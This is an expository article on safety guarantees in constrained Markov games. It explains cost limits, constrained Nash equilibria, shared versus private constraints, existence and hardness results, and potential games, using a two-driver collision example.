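# Safety guarantees in constrained Markov games with independent or non-cooperative learners

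## Games, cost limits and agents that learn together

A constrained Markov game is a mathematical model of several agents acting in one environment. Each agent pursues its own reward, and there are limits on the average costs of their joint behaviour. In the standard example, traffic, every driver wants to arrive quickly and the limit applies to collisions. Researchers also use the model for robots that share a workspace and for users who compete for capacity on a wireless network. The agents are usually computer programs that improve by reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error in which the program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more.

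The theory of how a single learner can respect a cost limit is old and fairly complete. But when several learners adapt at the same time without a shared aim, "the agents respect the limit" can mean several different things, and proving one does not prove the others.

### One agent under a cost limit

The single-agent model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which the mathematician Eitan Altman set out in a book of 1999. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, a reward function r(s, a), and one or more cost functions cⱼ(s, a), each with a limit dⱼ. At every step the agent observes the state, picks an action, receives the reward and incurs the costs. A policy π fixes, for each state, the probability of each action. Its reward value and cost values are expected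 sums over a whole run:

R(π) = E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  and  Cⱼ(π) = E[ Σₜ cⱼ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The expectation E averages over the starting state, the agent's own random choices and the random transitions. Authors keep the sums finite in different ways. Some stop after a fixed number of steps, some multiply the reward and cost at step t by a discount factor γᵗ with γ below 1, and some let the run end with a small probability at each step. Results usually carry over from one convention to another with minor changes. The agent's task is then to

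maximise R(π) subject to Cⱼ(π) ≤ dⱼ for every j.

A policy that meets all the limits is feasible, and the distance between its expected cost and the limit is its slack.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) describes two classical results that make this problem manageable. When there are finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy depends only on the current state, though it may have to randomise between actions to meet a limit exactly. The problem can also be written as a linear program whose unknowns are the frequencies with which the agent visits each pair of state and action. Reward and cost are both weighted sums of those frequencies, and the transition rule supplies the remaining equations.

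All of this assumes that P, r and the cost functions stay the same while the agent learns. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) calls this assumption stationarity, under which the same action in the same state brings the same reward at two different times and the transition probabilities do not depend on time. An agent can therefore keep using its past measurements of an action's cost, and more data only make the estimate more accurate.

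### Several agents in one environment

In a Markov game, n agents choose at once in every state. Their choices form a joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ), and both the transition rule P(s′ | s, a) and each agent's reward rᵢ(s, a) depend on all of it. Agent i draws its action from its own policy πᵢ, independently of the others' draws. The joint policy π is the collection of these separate policies, and π₋ᵢ denotes everyone's policy except agent i's. With cost functions and limits added, the model becomes a constrained Markov game, in which each agent i wants to

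maximise Rᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) subject to Cⱼ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≤ dⱼ for every j.

A CMDP is a constrained Markov game with one agent (n = 1). With more agents, agent i's objective and the policies it is allowed to use both depend on the other agents' policies, and there may be no joint policy that is best for everybody. Researchers therefore look for a constrained Nash equilibrium, a feasible joint policy in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy while still satisfying the constraints.

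A very small game is enough to show most of the difficulties. It has one state and lasts one step. Two drivers each choose slow or fast, so a policy is a single number: driver one goes fast with probability p, driver two with probability q. The cost is 1 if both go fast and 0 otherwise. Since the drivers choose independently, the expected cost is pq, and the limit is

pq ≤ 1/2.

The game comes in two versions, which differ only in the rewards. In the common-reward version both drivers receive 3 if both go slow, 2 if exactly one goes fast, and 4 if both go fast. Their expected reward is

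3(1 − p)(1 − q) + 2p(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q + 4pq = 3 − p − q + 3pq.

These numbers come from a counterexample in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023), which calls the two actions 1 and 2. The pair of actions that earns the highest reward is also the pair that incurs the cost. In the private-reward version, each driver receives 1 for going fast and 0 for going slow, whatever the other does, so only the constraint connects them. The expected rewards are p for driver one and q for driver two.

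### Why a second learner makes the world drift

From agent i's point of view, the other agents are part of the environment. As long as they follow the policies π₋ᵢ, agent i meets the transition rule and the cost function

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

cᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) c(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

where the sums run over everything the others might do. If the others hold their policies fixed, these are ordinary fixed functions, and agent i faces a CMDP that any single-agent method can solve. Jordan, Barakat and He (2024), in *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, point out that algorithms in which the agents take turns rely on exactly this. Everyone but one agent freezes, that agent solves its CMDP, and then the turn passes.

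If the agents don't take turns learning, π₋ᵢ changes while agent i is still learning, and Pᵢ and cᵢ change with it, even though the underlying game stays the same. This is called nonstationarity. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that an agent's expected return can therefore change when neither its own policy nor the game has, which invalidates the convergence guarantees of standard single-agent algorithms. The same argument applies to costs, where the effect is more harmful.

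In the small game, driver one's expected cost is zero if it goes slow and q if it goes fast, where q is the probability that driver two goes fast. Suppose q is 0.4. Driver one measures this correctly, concludes that it can always go fast, and sets its own probability of going fast, p, to 1, for an expected cost of 0.4. Driver two then moves to q = 0.7, which raises the expected cost to 0.7, well over the limit, even though driver one has not changed its policy again and made no measurement error. An outdated estimate of reward only loses some reward until new data correct it, but with an outdated estimate of cost, the drivers may break the limit well before the data show it.

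In this example the damage equals p times the change in q, so a small step by driver two would have done little harm. Convergence proofs for constrained games use this by restricting either which agents move at a given time or how far each may move.

### Shared and private constraints

In the two-driver game, both drivers share one cost and one limit. A shared constraint suits collisions because whether an action causes a crash depends on what the other drivers do. Alatur and colleagues illustrate this with an intersection and call such constraints "coupled". Jordan and colleagues also assume a single cost function common to all agents. They consider the case of differing costs harder and leave it to later work.

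A private constraint belongs to one agent, but other agents' behaviour can affect whether that agent meets it. In *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021), each agent has its own cost functions and limits, and its immediate cost depends only on the state and its own action. Other agents' actions can affect its later costs by changing the next state. The paper gives the example of a car that runs a red light. The other cars may be in no immediate danger of hitting a pedestrian, but the disrupted traffic can soon create that danger.

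Shared and private constraints differ formally in which policy changes an agent may consider. As defined in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2025), a change by one agent under a shared constraint must respect the limits that apply to everyone. Under private constraints, which the paper calls "non-shared", it must respect only that agent's own limits. Suppose driver one tolerated an expected collision cost of 1/2 and driver two only 1/4. Driver one could then raise pq to 0.4, which is within its own limit but exceeds driver two's. Driver two could still get back within its limit by slowing down. If its cost depended only on driver one's speed, it could do nothing. Jordan and Kamgarpour consider it a realistic concern for safety limits that violations by some players may leave others without any feasible response.

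Kushwaha and colleagues note that a shared limit can be split into private ones when the total cost is a sum of terms that each depend on one agent's action, since each agent can then keep its own term small. Collision avoidance is hard to split this way because the danger depends on the agents' combined actions. Even so, research on private limits is growing. In *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Locally Constrained Markov Games*, for example, each agent penalizes its own violations and adjusts the penalty using its own observations.

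### Who the other learners are

An agent's safety guarantees also depend on how the other agents adapt. The easiest case is when its teammates run the same algorithm. Gu and colleagues study this case with agents that share one reward, update one after another, and keep every update small. Each agent is uncertain about its teammates' next policies but knows the rule that produces them, and that rule accounts for every agent's cost limits.

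An independent learner has its own reward and exchanges no messages with other agents. In the protocol of Jordan and colleagues, each agent sees the shared state, its own action, its own reward and the common cost, but not the other agents' actions or policies. Independent learning is attractive in practice because the learning problem does not grow exponentially with the number of agents, nobody has to disclose private data, and the system needs no central node that can communicate with everyone. The word "independent" describes only what an agent can see. The convergence proof still assumes that every agent runs the prescribed algorithm, which takes the cost into account.

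A self-interested agent that ignores the constraint pursues only its own reward. It doesn't aim to violate the limit, but it will do so when that increases its reward, and it will comply only when compliance happens to suit its reward. This could happen with cars from different manufacturers, each tuned for its own customers' travel time, if one manufacturer left the shared limit out of its objective.

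An adversary acts to raise the cost, even if that lowers its own reward. In the private-reward version of the two-driver game, an adversary looks the same as a selfish driver because both always go fast. In the common-reward version, they can behave differently. Driver two's reward changes at the rate 3p − 1 as q rises, so if driver one goes fast less than a third of the time, a selfish driver two prefers to go slow, while an adversary still goes fast.

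Kushwaha and colleagues report that work on safe multi-agent learning mostly addresses cooperative settings, and they list competitive settings among the open problems. They observe that if other agents act recklessly, an agent may be unable to guarantee its own safety without giving up a great deal of reward.

### Three promises of safety

A claim that a learning method is "safe" can amount to any of three promises.

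Equilibrium safety means that the constraints hold at the joint policy to which learning converges. For a single constraint, that policy satisfies C(π) ≤ d. Equilibrium safety doesn't guarantee that the constraints hold during learning, which may be acceptable if the agents train in a simulator and are deployed only after training.

Safety during learning means that the constraints hold at every joint policy the agents play, so that C(π⁽ᵗ⁾) ≤ d in every round t. Agents that learn on a real road need this. According to Kushwaha and colleagues, most theoretical results cover only the final policy. Guarantees for the intermediate policies are much harder to obtain and typically require extra assumptions, such as a safe starting policy. Two methods with convergence proofs for potential games, in which one function tracks every agent's incentives, differ in whether they guarantee safety during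 learning. Jordan and Kamgarpour prove that their updates stay in the feasible set if they start strictly inside it, and they note that the earlier algorithm of Jordan and colleagues, designed for Markov games, lacks this guarantee for its intermediate policies.

Worst-case safety is a property of one agent's policy. It means that C(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≤ d for all policies π₋ᵢ of the other agents, so the constraint holds whatever they do, whether or not they are learning.

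These guarantees are related, but they do not form a simple ranking from weak to strong. If the agents' policies converge, safety during learning implies equilibrium safety, because expected cost varies continuously with the policies, so constraints that hold in every round also hold for the final policy. Safety during learning does not imply worst-case safety, because it covers only the rounds that the prescribed algorithms produce together and lapses as soon as one agent deviates. An agent that follows a worst-case safe policy from the first round satisfies the constraint in every round, but it may give up a lot of reward. Such a policy may not exist, since no choice of πᵢ can affect a cost that depends only on the other agents.

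All three promises, as stated here, limit expected cost, not the cost of every run. One play of the two-driver game incurs a cost of either 0 or 1. A joint policy with pq = 1/2 is feasible, even though both drivers go fast in half of all encounters. In longer games, a joint policy can meet the limit on average and still have rarer, larger failures. If the limit is 1 over a hundred steps, for example, a policy that incurs a cost of 100 in one run out of a hundred and nothing in the rest is feasible. Because costs are never negative, the limit does restrict the extremes a little. At most one run in ten can incur a cost of ten times the limit or more.

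Other kinds of limit are stricter about single runs. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes both expected-cost limits and probabilistic ones, which require the total cost of a run to stay within the limit with at least a stated probability. Kushwaha and colleagues add limits on the average cost of the worst few per cent of runs, and limits that must hold at every time step. Engineers often enforce the latter with a separate filter that overrides dangerous actions. An expected-cost limit also limits the probability of failure if a failure costs 1, everything else costs 0, and a run can fail only once. The bound pq ≤ 1/2 is of this type. It caps the chance that both drivers go fast at one encounter in two, and guaranteeing a lower chance requires a smaller number on the right-hand side.

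## What a constrained Nash equilibrium promises, and when one exists

An ordinary Nash equilibrium is a joint policy from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. A constrained Nash equilibrium applies the cost limits twice, once to the joint policy itself and once to every change an agent might consider. Write π* for the joint policy and π*₋ᵢ for everyone's part in it except agent i's. Under a shared constraint, π* is a constrained Nash equilibrium if Cⱼ(π*) ≤ dⱼ for every j and if

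Rᵢ(πᵢ, π*₋ᵢ) ≤ Rᵢ(π*)

for every agent i and every policy πᵢ that keeps (πᵢ, π*₋ᵢ) within the same limits. Under private constraints, πᵢ has to respect only agent i's own limits. Economists and control engineers call the same concept a generalised Nash equilibrium.

Learning algorithms usually get close to such a point without reaching it, so convergence theorems allow a tolerance ε. In an ε-approximate equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε in reward by making a feasible change. Both Alatur and colleagues and Jordan and Kamgarpour apply the tolerance only to reward, so the joint policy must still satisfy the cost constraints exactly.

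### What the definition takes for granted

A constrained Nash equilibrium satisfies the constraints by definition, so any method that converges to one delivers equilibrium safety. But the definition doesn't explain why an agent would keep to the limit. An unconstrained Nash equilibrium is self-enforcing because no agent can increase its reward by deviating alone. At a constrained equilibrium, an agent may gain substantial reward by breaking the limit, because the definition only rules out gains from deviations that respect it.

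In the private-reward version of the two-driver game, driver one earns p, driver two earns q, and the expected cost, pq, may not exceed 1/2. At p = q = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707, the expected cost is exactly 1/2, so neither driver can go fast more often without exceeding the limit. If driver one always went fast anyway, its reward would rise from 0.707 to 1 and the expected cost would rise to 0.707. If both drivers always went fast, they would incur the cost at every encounter. This outcome, p = q = 1, is the only Nash equilibrium of the game without the limit.

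Something outside the equilibrium concept must therefore make agents respect the limit. A designer may build the limit into every agent's learning rule, a filter may block violating policies, or a regulator may punish violations. Without any of these, a proof of convergence to a constrained equilibrium is little help in predicting what self-interested agents will do.

### Who bears the cost of safety

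The two-driver game has a whole curve of equilibria. If driver two goes fast with probability q, driver one's best feasible reply is p = 1 when q is at most 1/2, and p = 1/(2q) when q is larger. Driver two's reply to p follows the same formula. Both drivers are at their best reply exactly when

pq = 1/2, with p and q both between 1/2 and 1.

The points (1, 0.5), (0.8, 0.625), (0.707, 0.707) and (0.5, 1) all qualify. They are equally safe, since each has an expected cost of 1/2, but they divide the lost earnings very differently. Without the limit, each driver would earn 1. At (1, 0.5), driver two gives up half of that and driver one gives up nothing. At (0.707, 0.707), each gives up about 0.29.

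An agent that refuses to adapt can get the equilibrium on the curve that is best for itself. Suppose driver two commits to q = 1. Driver one's fastest feasible reply is p = 1/2, and the outcome (0.5, 1) is a constrained Nash equilibrium. Driver two may have chosen q = 1 because it respects the limit and found it could go fast, or because it never considered the limit. The final policies and the expected cost are the same in both cases.

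The total reward, p + q, is also highest at the two ends of the curve, where a single driver does all the slowing down. Along the curve it equals p + 1/(2p), which is 1.5 at the ends and 1.414 in the middle. In this game p + q is a potential function, which means that when one driver alone changes its policy, p + q changes by exactly as much as that driver's reward. Alatur and colleagues prove that a feasible policy with the highest potential is always an equilibrium, so both ends are equilibria.

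This ordering depends on the rewards, not the constraint. In the common-reward version, the same curve consists of equilibria, but the drivers' shared reward along it is 4.5 − (p + q), so the middle is now best, at 3.09, and the ends are worst, at 3. That version also has two equilibria away from the curve. At p = q = 0, both drivers go slow and earn 3. At p = q = 1/3, neither driver's choice alone affects the reward, and both earn 2.67. At this last point the drivers have identical interests and the constraint has plenty of slack. Both would earn more by going slow together, but neither can get there by changing only its own behavior.

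### One price for everybody

Since a game can have many constrained equilibria, researchers have looked for a principled way to single one out. The usual way starts from the price that each agent implicitly puts on the constraint. For a given q, driver one maximises p subject to pq ≤ 1/2. Attach a price λ₁ ≥ 0 to the cost, called a Lagrange multiplier, and consider

p + λ₁(1/2 − pq).

At an equilibrium where p is below 1, the derivative with respect to p must be zero, so 1 − λ₁q = 0 and λ₁ = 1/q. Likewise, for driver two, λ₂ = 1/p when q is below 1. Each multiplier measures how much a driver gains per unit increase in the limit. If the limit rose by a small amount δ, driver one could raise p by δ/q. At (0.8, 0.625), λ₁ is 1.6 and λ₂ is 1.25, so a slightly higher limit benefits driver one, who is already going faster, more than driver two.

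If the two multipliers must be equal, then 1/q = 1/p, so p = q = 0.707 and the common multiplier is about 1.414. Among all the equilibria in which both drivers hold back, only this even split meets the requirement. *Stability of Lagrangian Generalized Nash Equilibriums* (2026) calls the requirement of a common multiplier a "powerful equilibrium selection mechanism".

J. B. Rosen introduced the general idea in 1965 as normalised equilibrium. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) explains that the agents' multipliers can differ but must satisfy λᵢ = βᵢλ₀, where the positive weights βᵢ are chosen in advance. In the two-driver game this means p/q = β₁/β₂. Weights in the ratio 3 to 2 select (0.866, 0.577), and ratios from 1:2 to 2:1 cover the entire curve. The choice of weights therefore determines how the burden of safety is divided between the agents. With equal weights the multipliers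 are equal, as *On local uniqueness of normalized Nash equilibria* (2022) notes, and the result is usually called a variational equilibrium. *A Shared-Constraint Approach to Multi-leader Multi-follower Games* (2012) compares equal multipliers to a uniform auction price and unequal ones to prices that discriminate between buyers.

The comparison holds without qualification only if the feasible set is jointly convex, meaning that any mixture of two feasible joint policies is also feasible. The two-driver game's feasible set is not jointly convex. Both (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) are feasible, but their midpoint, (0.75, 0.75), has an expected cost of 0.5625, which exceeds the limit. As a result, the two ends of the curve also pass the equal-multiplier test. At (1, 0.5), driver one's probability is also capped at 1, so its multiplier can be any number from 0 to 2, including driver two's multiplier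 of 1. The same is true at (0.5, 1) with the drivers swapped.

*Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games* (Tatarenko and Kamgarpour, 2025) defines a variational equilibrium more strictly, in a way that excludes the middle. It adds up the agents' marginal rewards and requires that no move to another feasible joint action increase the sum. In the two-driver game this means maximising p + q, which only the ends do. The two definitions agree in jointly convex games with concave rewards. Games with collision limits of the form pq ≤ d are outside that class, so a claim that an algorithm finds "the" variational equilibrium of such a game needs checking.

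Someone also has to set the common multiplier, because selfish agents that each keep their own have no reason to arrive at the same value. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour add an artificial player who chooses only the multiplier and gains by raising it whenever the agents violate the constraint. Each real agent then maximises its own reward minus the multiplier times the cost. In practice, the artificial player is either a coordinator who announces the multiplier to everyone or a calculation that every agent performs identically from the same public measurement of the cost. In *How to use Rosen's normalised equilibrium*, a regulator computes the multiplier and uses it as a threat, after which the agents play a game without a joint constraint.

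A correct penalty can be consistent with the even split without giving either driver an incentive to choose it. At a penalty of 1.414, driver one's net reward is p(1 − 1.414q), which is zero for every p when q = 0.707. Driver one is then indifferent between all its policies, and if q falls slightly, it prefers to go fast all the time.

Giving every player the same multiplier on a shared constraint has nevertheless become so standard that many papers do not mention assuming it, according to *Non-Normalized Solutions of Generalized Nash Equilibrium in Autonomous Racing* (2025). *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Solutions in Dynamic Games With Shared Constraints* (2025) gives a driving example in which a shared constraint stops car two from passing car three. One would expect car three to use its position to block car two. In the equal-multiplier solution it does not, and the paper argues that car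 three would not have chosen this under any other reasonable condition. The equal-multiplier equilibrium can therefore be a poor guide to how competitors behave. It suits designers better, since they can decide that the players should share the burden and impose equal multipliers.

### When an equilibrium exists

Learners can converge to an equilibrium only if one exists, and constraints make existence harder to prove. Proofs that follow John Nash's approach take the map from a joint policy to every agent's best replies and show that it maps some joint policy to itself. The standard argument requires each agent's set of options to be convex and the best replies to vary without sudden jumps. With constraints, an agent's set of options depends on what the other agents do, and it can change abruptly or become empty.

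Jordan and Kamgarpour give an example of an abrupt change. Two players choose numbers x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 and must satisfy (x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2) ≥ 0. If x₁ is just below 1/2, player two must stay at or below 1/2, and if x₁ is just above 1/2, player two must stay at or above it. An arbitrarily small move by one player can therefore force the other from one half of its range to the other. The known existence theorems exclude such changes in different ways.

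The oldest existence theorem, proved by Gérard Debreu in 1952, covers both private and shared constraints, but requires that every agent have a feasible reply whatever the others choose. The two-driver game meets this condition because a driver can always go slow. Rosen's 1965 theorem drops this requirement but needs a shared constraint with a jointly convex feasible set, so it does not cover the two-driver game. Jordan and Kamgarpour point out that even simple constraints built from products of two agents' choices usually violate joint convexity. Expected costs in games with randomised policies typically involve such products.

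#### Markov games and the Slater condition

In 2000, Eitan Altman and Adam Shwartz proved the first general existence result for Markov games with finitely many states and actions and private constraints. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2021) describe the method in *Stationary Markov Nash equilibria for nonzero-sum constrained ARAT Markov games*. Once the other agents' policies are fixed, each agent faces a CMDP and can find its best reply by solving a linear program over visit frequencies. The programs are coupled because each agent's solution changes the data in the others' programs. A set of frequencies that solves all the programs at once is a constrained Nash equilibrium, and a fixed-point theorem shows that one exists.

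For this argument to work, the solution of each linear program must not jump when the other agents change their policies slightly. The Slater condition ensures this by requiring positive slack. An agent with only one way to meet its limit exactly could lose it after a tiny change by somebody else, whereas an agent with slack to spare still has feasible policies nearby. The condition comes in two strengths. The ordinary version, which Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau use, is

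for every π₋ᵢ there is a πᵢ with Cᵢⱼ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) < dᵢⱼ for every j,

where Cᵢⱼ and dᵢⱼ are agent i's own costs and limits. The agent may choose its reply after seeing what the others do. The strong version appears in the work of Altman, Avrachenkov and colleagues (2008), in *Constrained cost-coupled stochastic games with independent state processes*. For some fixed margin η > 0, it requires that

there is a πᵢ with Cᵢⱼ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≤ dᵢⱼ − η for every π₋ᵢ and every j.

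Each agent must now have a single policy that satisfies its safety constraints with a margin, whatever policies the other agents play, although the equilibrium need not use that policy.

The two versions of the condition can differ when an agent has more than one limit. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road, and the first swerves left with probability a and the second with probability b. Driver one wants the probability that it goes left while the other goes right, a(1 − b), to be at most 0.3, and wants the same limit on the probability that it goes right while the other goes left, (1 − a)b. If driver one knows b, it can set a = b. Both probabilities are then b(1 − b), which never exceeds 0.25, so the ordinary condition holds. But no single a works against every b, because b = 0 requires a to be at most 0.3 and b = 1 requires it to be at least 0.7. In a one-step game with one limit and one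 opponent, the two versions are equivalent by von Neumann's minimax theorem.

Altman and colleagues apply the strong version to a setting in which each player controls and observes only its own state, but its costs depend on the states and actions of all players. Their example is a set of mobile phones that transmit to one base station, interfere with each other's signals, and each have a limit on average transmission power. They prove that an equilibrium exists in which every player's policy depends only on its own current state. They also assume that players do not observe their costs, since a player could use them to estimate the others' states and actions. Many learning algorithms let agents observe their costs, so the theorem does not automatically apply to them.

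Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau prove that equilibria also exist for very general state spaces under the ordinary Slater condition, but they assume that every reward, every constraint function and the transition rule is a sum of terms that each depend on one player's action. This excludes a collision penalty that is zero unless both drivers go fast, because it can't be written as such a sum. Their later paper, *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games* (Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, 2023), removes this assumption but keeps the ordinary Slater condition and some continuity requirements. It covers games with any number of players that end after a finite expected time, including discounted games as a special case. *On approximate and weak correlated equilibria in constrained discounted stochastic games* (2022) proves the existence of approximate equilibria. It replaces the original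 game with one that has countably many states and slightly looser limits, finds an equilibrium there, and converts it into an approximate equilibrium of the original game.

These theorems also apply to a shared constraint, which one can treat as the same private constraint given to every agent. The Slater condition then becomes harder to meet, because each agent must be able to bring the shared cost below the limit on its own, whatever the others do. Two drivers can easily meet it. But if there are three drivers and the constraint limits collisions between any two of them, the third cannot prevent a collision between the first and the second, so the condition fails if the limit is tight enough.

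#### Shared constraints without joint convexity

Jordan and Kamgarpour's theorem (2025, revised 2026) covers some of the games that the older results miss. It requires the constraint to be shared and playerwise concave, which means that if the other agents' policies stay fixed, the policies still open to one agent form a convex set. It also requires that wherever the joint policy touches one or more limits, every player can move in some direction that creates slack in all of those limits. Agents don't need to have a feasible reply in every situation, and the feasible set may be curved or even fall into separate pieces.

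The usual proof fails here because simultaneous best replies can leave the feasible set. In the two-driver game, the best reply to 1/2 is 1, so if both drivers start at 1/2 and reply at the same time, they reach the infeasible point (1, 1). Jordan and Kamgarpour let the players reply one after another, so each reply starts and ends at a feasible point. They must then show that this sequence of replies leaves some joint policy unchanged, on a set that may not be convex.

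For this, the proof uses a more general fixed-point theorem, which requires only that the set be contractible, meaning that one can shrink it continuously to a point without leaving it. The shrinking also goes player by player. With the other players' choices fixed, player one's feasible choices form a convex set, so one can slide every point along player one's direction to the centre of that set. Repeating this for the next player removes another dimension, and after the last player a single point remains. The boundary condition guarantees that the centres move continuously. If the feasible set has several separate pieces, the argument applies to each, so each piece contains an equilibrium. No player can move alone from one piece to another, so the agents' starting point may determine where they end up.

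The theorem concerns static games, in which players choose once. Jordan and Kamgarpour list Markov games among the cases still open, because their rewards and costs are generally not playerwise concave. An agent's choice in one state changes how often it reaches other states, so its expected cost is no longer a simple weighted average of the costs of each action.

### How private limits can leave no equilibrium

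Jordan and Kamgarpour use a two-player game to show that the restriction to shared constraints matters. Player one chooses x₁ and player two chooses x₂, both between 0 and 1, and each wants their own number to be as small as possible. Player one's private constraint is x₂ ≥ 1/2, and player two's is x₁ ≥ 1/2. The numbers could represent how much care each player takes on the road, where care takes effort and each player's safety depends entirely on the other's care.

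At any feasible point both numbers are at least 1/2. Player one can then raise its reward by cutting its own number to 0. Its own constraint still holds because it involves only x₂. The cut violates player two's constraint, but player one does not have to respect that constraint. Player two can do the same, so the game has no constrained Nash equilibrium. Debreu's theorem does not apply because a player has no feasible reply when its partner takes too little care.

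If the two limits become shared, so that each player must respect both, the cut to 0 is no longer allowed and (0.5, 0.5) is an equilibrium. The rewards and limits themselves do not change. In general, making limits shared rules out some deviations and so can only add equilibria. Most earlier work takes the shared constraint as given, but Braouezec and Kiani (2021), in *Economic foundations of generalized games with shared constraint*, derive it from the individual constraints and ask how binding agreements affect the number of equilibria.

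An equilibrium can still exist when players have private limits, but it may put the whole burden of meeting them on one player. Suppose that in the two-driver game, driver one's private limit on pq is 1/2 and driver two's is 1/4. Driver two will keep pq at or below 1/4, so driver one always has slack under its own limit and speeds up until p = 1. That leaves driver two at q = 1/4. This is the only equilibrium, and in it the driver with the stricter limit does all the slowing down.

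### How hard an equilibrium is to find

An equilibrium can exist and still be hard to compute. Even finding a feasible joint policy can be difficult. In the two-driver game, both drivers can go slow, but a game with many actions and several limits may have no such obvious choice. Jordan and Kamgarpour cite a 1986 result by Hans Witsenhausen showing that finding a feasible policy is NP-hard even for two players whose constraint functions are linear in each player's own choice. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for a large class of other problems that no one has solved quickly despite decades of work. For this reason, many algorithms, including the barrier method that Jordan and Kamgarpour propose, require the user to supply a feasible starting policy.

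Even with a feasible start, the second difficulty remains, which is computing an equilibrium. Finding even an approximate Nash equilibrium of a general game without constraints is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but no known method finds it quickly in every case. Constrained games inherit this hardness because a constrained game whose limits never bind is an ordinary game. Constraints can also make easy games hard. Linear programming solves one-step, two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, in polynomial time (*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, 2026). Jordan and Kamgarpour report that convex-concave zero-sum games become intractable once the players have private constraints that depend on each other's choices. They are tractable again if the constraint is shared and the feasible set is jointly convex.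 Outside such cases, provable methods rely on special structure in the rewards, and potential games are the main example.

Another option is to settle for a correlated equilibrium, which is a weaker requirement than a Nash equilibrium. The agents receive recommendations from a common random source, and none of them gains by departing from its own. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* notes that such an equilibrium can be computed in polynomial time for many large classes of unconstrained games. With constraints, every constrained Nash equilibrium is still a correlated one, so a correlated equilibrium exists whenever a constrained Nash equilibrium does. The theory is less settled in the constrained case, however. According to *On characterization and existence of constrained correlated equilibria in Markov games* (2025), considering only deterministic departures is enough without constraints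 but gives a weaker notion of equilibrium with them.

Correlation would also help the drivers divide the burden. Suppose they toss a public coin before each encounter, and play (1, 0.5) on heads and (0.5, 1) on tails. The expected cost is still 1/2, and each driver now earns 0.75 on average, more than the 0.707 from the even split. Neither can gain by a change that respects the limit. But both drivers have to see the same coin and follow it, and independent learners have no such signal.

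## Potential games and learning by turns

Most convergence proofs for constrained Markov games assume that the agents' rewards have a potential. This is a single function Φ of the joint policy that satisfies

Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Rᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Rᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

for every agent i, any two policies πᵢ and πᵢ′ of that agent, and any policies π₋ᵢ of the others. The agents may want different things, and one agent's gain may hurt another, but whoever improves its own reward also raises Φ by the same amount. Alatur and colleagues call a game with a potential and shared cost limits a constrained Markov potential game. The costs play no part in Φ. Jordan and Kamgarpour ask for slightly less, since their equation has to hold only when both joint policies are feasible.

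### Which games have a potential

If all agents receive the same reward, that reward is the potential. If each agent's reward and state depend only on its own actions, the sum of the rewards is a potential, as with p + q in the private-reward version of the two-driver game. The cost may still depend on all agents.

Congestion games are the best-known potential games with competing agents. Each agent picks from a set of shared resources, such as roads, and a road's payoff depends only on how many agents use it. The potential is the sum, over all roads, of the road's payoff with one user, with two users, and so on up to its current number of users. When a driver leaves a road with three users for a road with one, the potential loses the first road's three-user payoff and gains the second road's two-user payoff, which is exactly the change in the driver's own reward.

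This works in a game with one state. With several states, a potential in each state does not guarantee one for the whole game. Suppose two drivers reach a second state only if both go fast, and there driver one earns 1 and driver two loses 1. Each state has a potential, because no reward varies in the first and nobody makes a choice in the second. But if the drivers go fast with probabilities p and q, their expected rewards over the whole run are R₁ = pq and R₂ = −pq. Suppose both start slow, then driver one speeds up, driver two speeds up, driver one slows down, and driver two slows down. The moving driver's reward changes by 0, −1, −1 and 0. A potential would have to change by the same amounts, a total fall of 2, and also return to its starting value because both drivers are slow again, so none exists.

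*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (2021) traces such failures to the agents' influence on how much time they spend in each state. If their actions do not affect which state comes next, these failures do not occur, and the potentials of the separate states sum to an overall potential. The paper also gives an example of the reverse, a game that has an overall potential but lacks one in some states. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) also gives counterexamples and leaves open which conditions are necessary and sufficient.

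Few realistic games are known to have a potential. In *Markov α-Potential Games*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) identify the field's two main obstacles as the lack of provable real-world examples and the difficulty of checking a given game. Alatur and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 version of their paper that even the congestion game in their experiments may not have a potential. Traffic is the usual motivation for this theory, but the theorems may not apply to a traffic model even if it is called a congestion game.

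### From the potential to an equilibrium

Let π* be a feasible joint policy with the highest potential of all feasible joint policies. Suppose it were not a constrained Nash equilibrium. Then some agent i would have a policy πᵢ that keeps (πᵢ, π*₋ᵢ) feasible and raises its reward, so that

Φ(πᵢ, π*₋ᵢ) − Φ(π*) = Rᵢ(πᵢ, π*₋ᵢ) − Rᵢ(π*) > 0.

But then (πᵢ, π*₋ᵢ) would be a feasible policy with a higher potential than π*, which contradicts the choice of π*. If there are finitely many states and actions and at least one feasible policy, a maximiser exists, so these games have an equilibrium even without a Slater condition or convexity.

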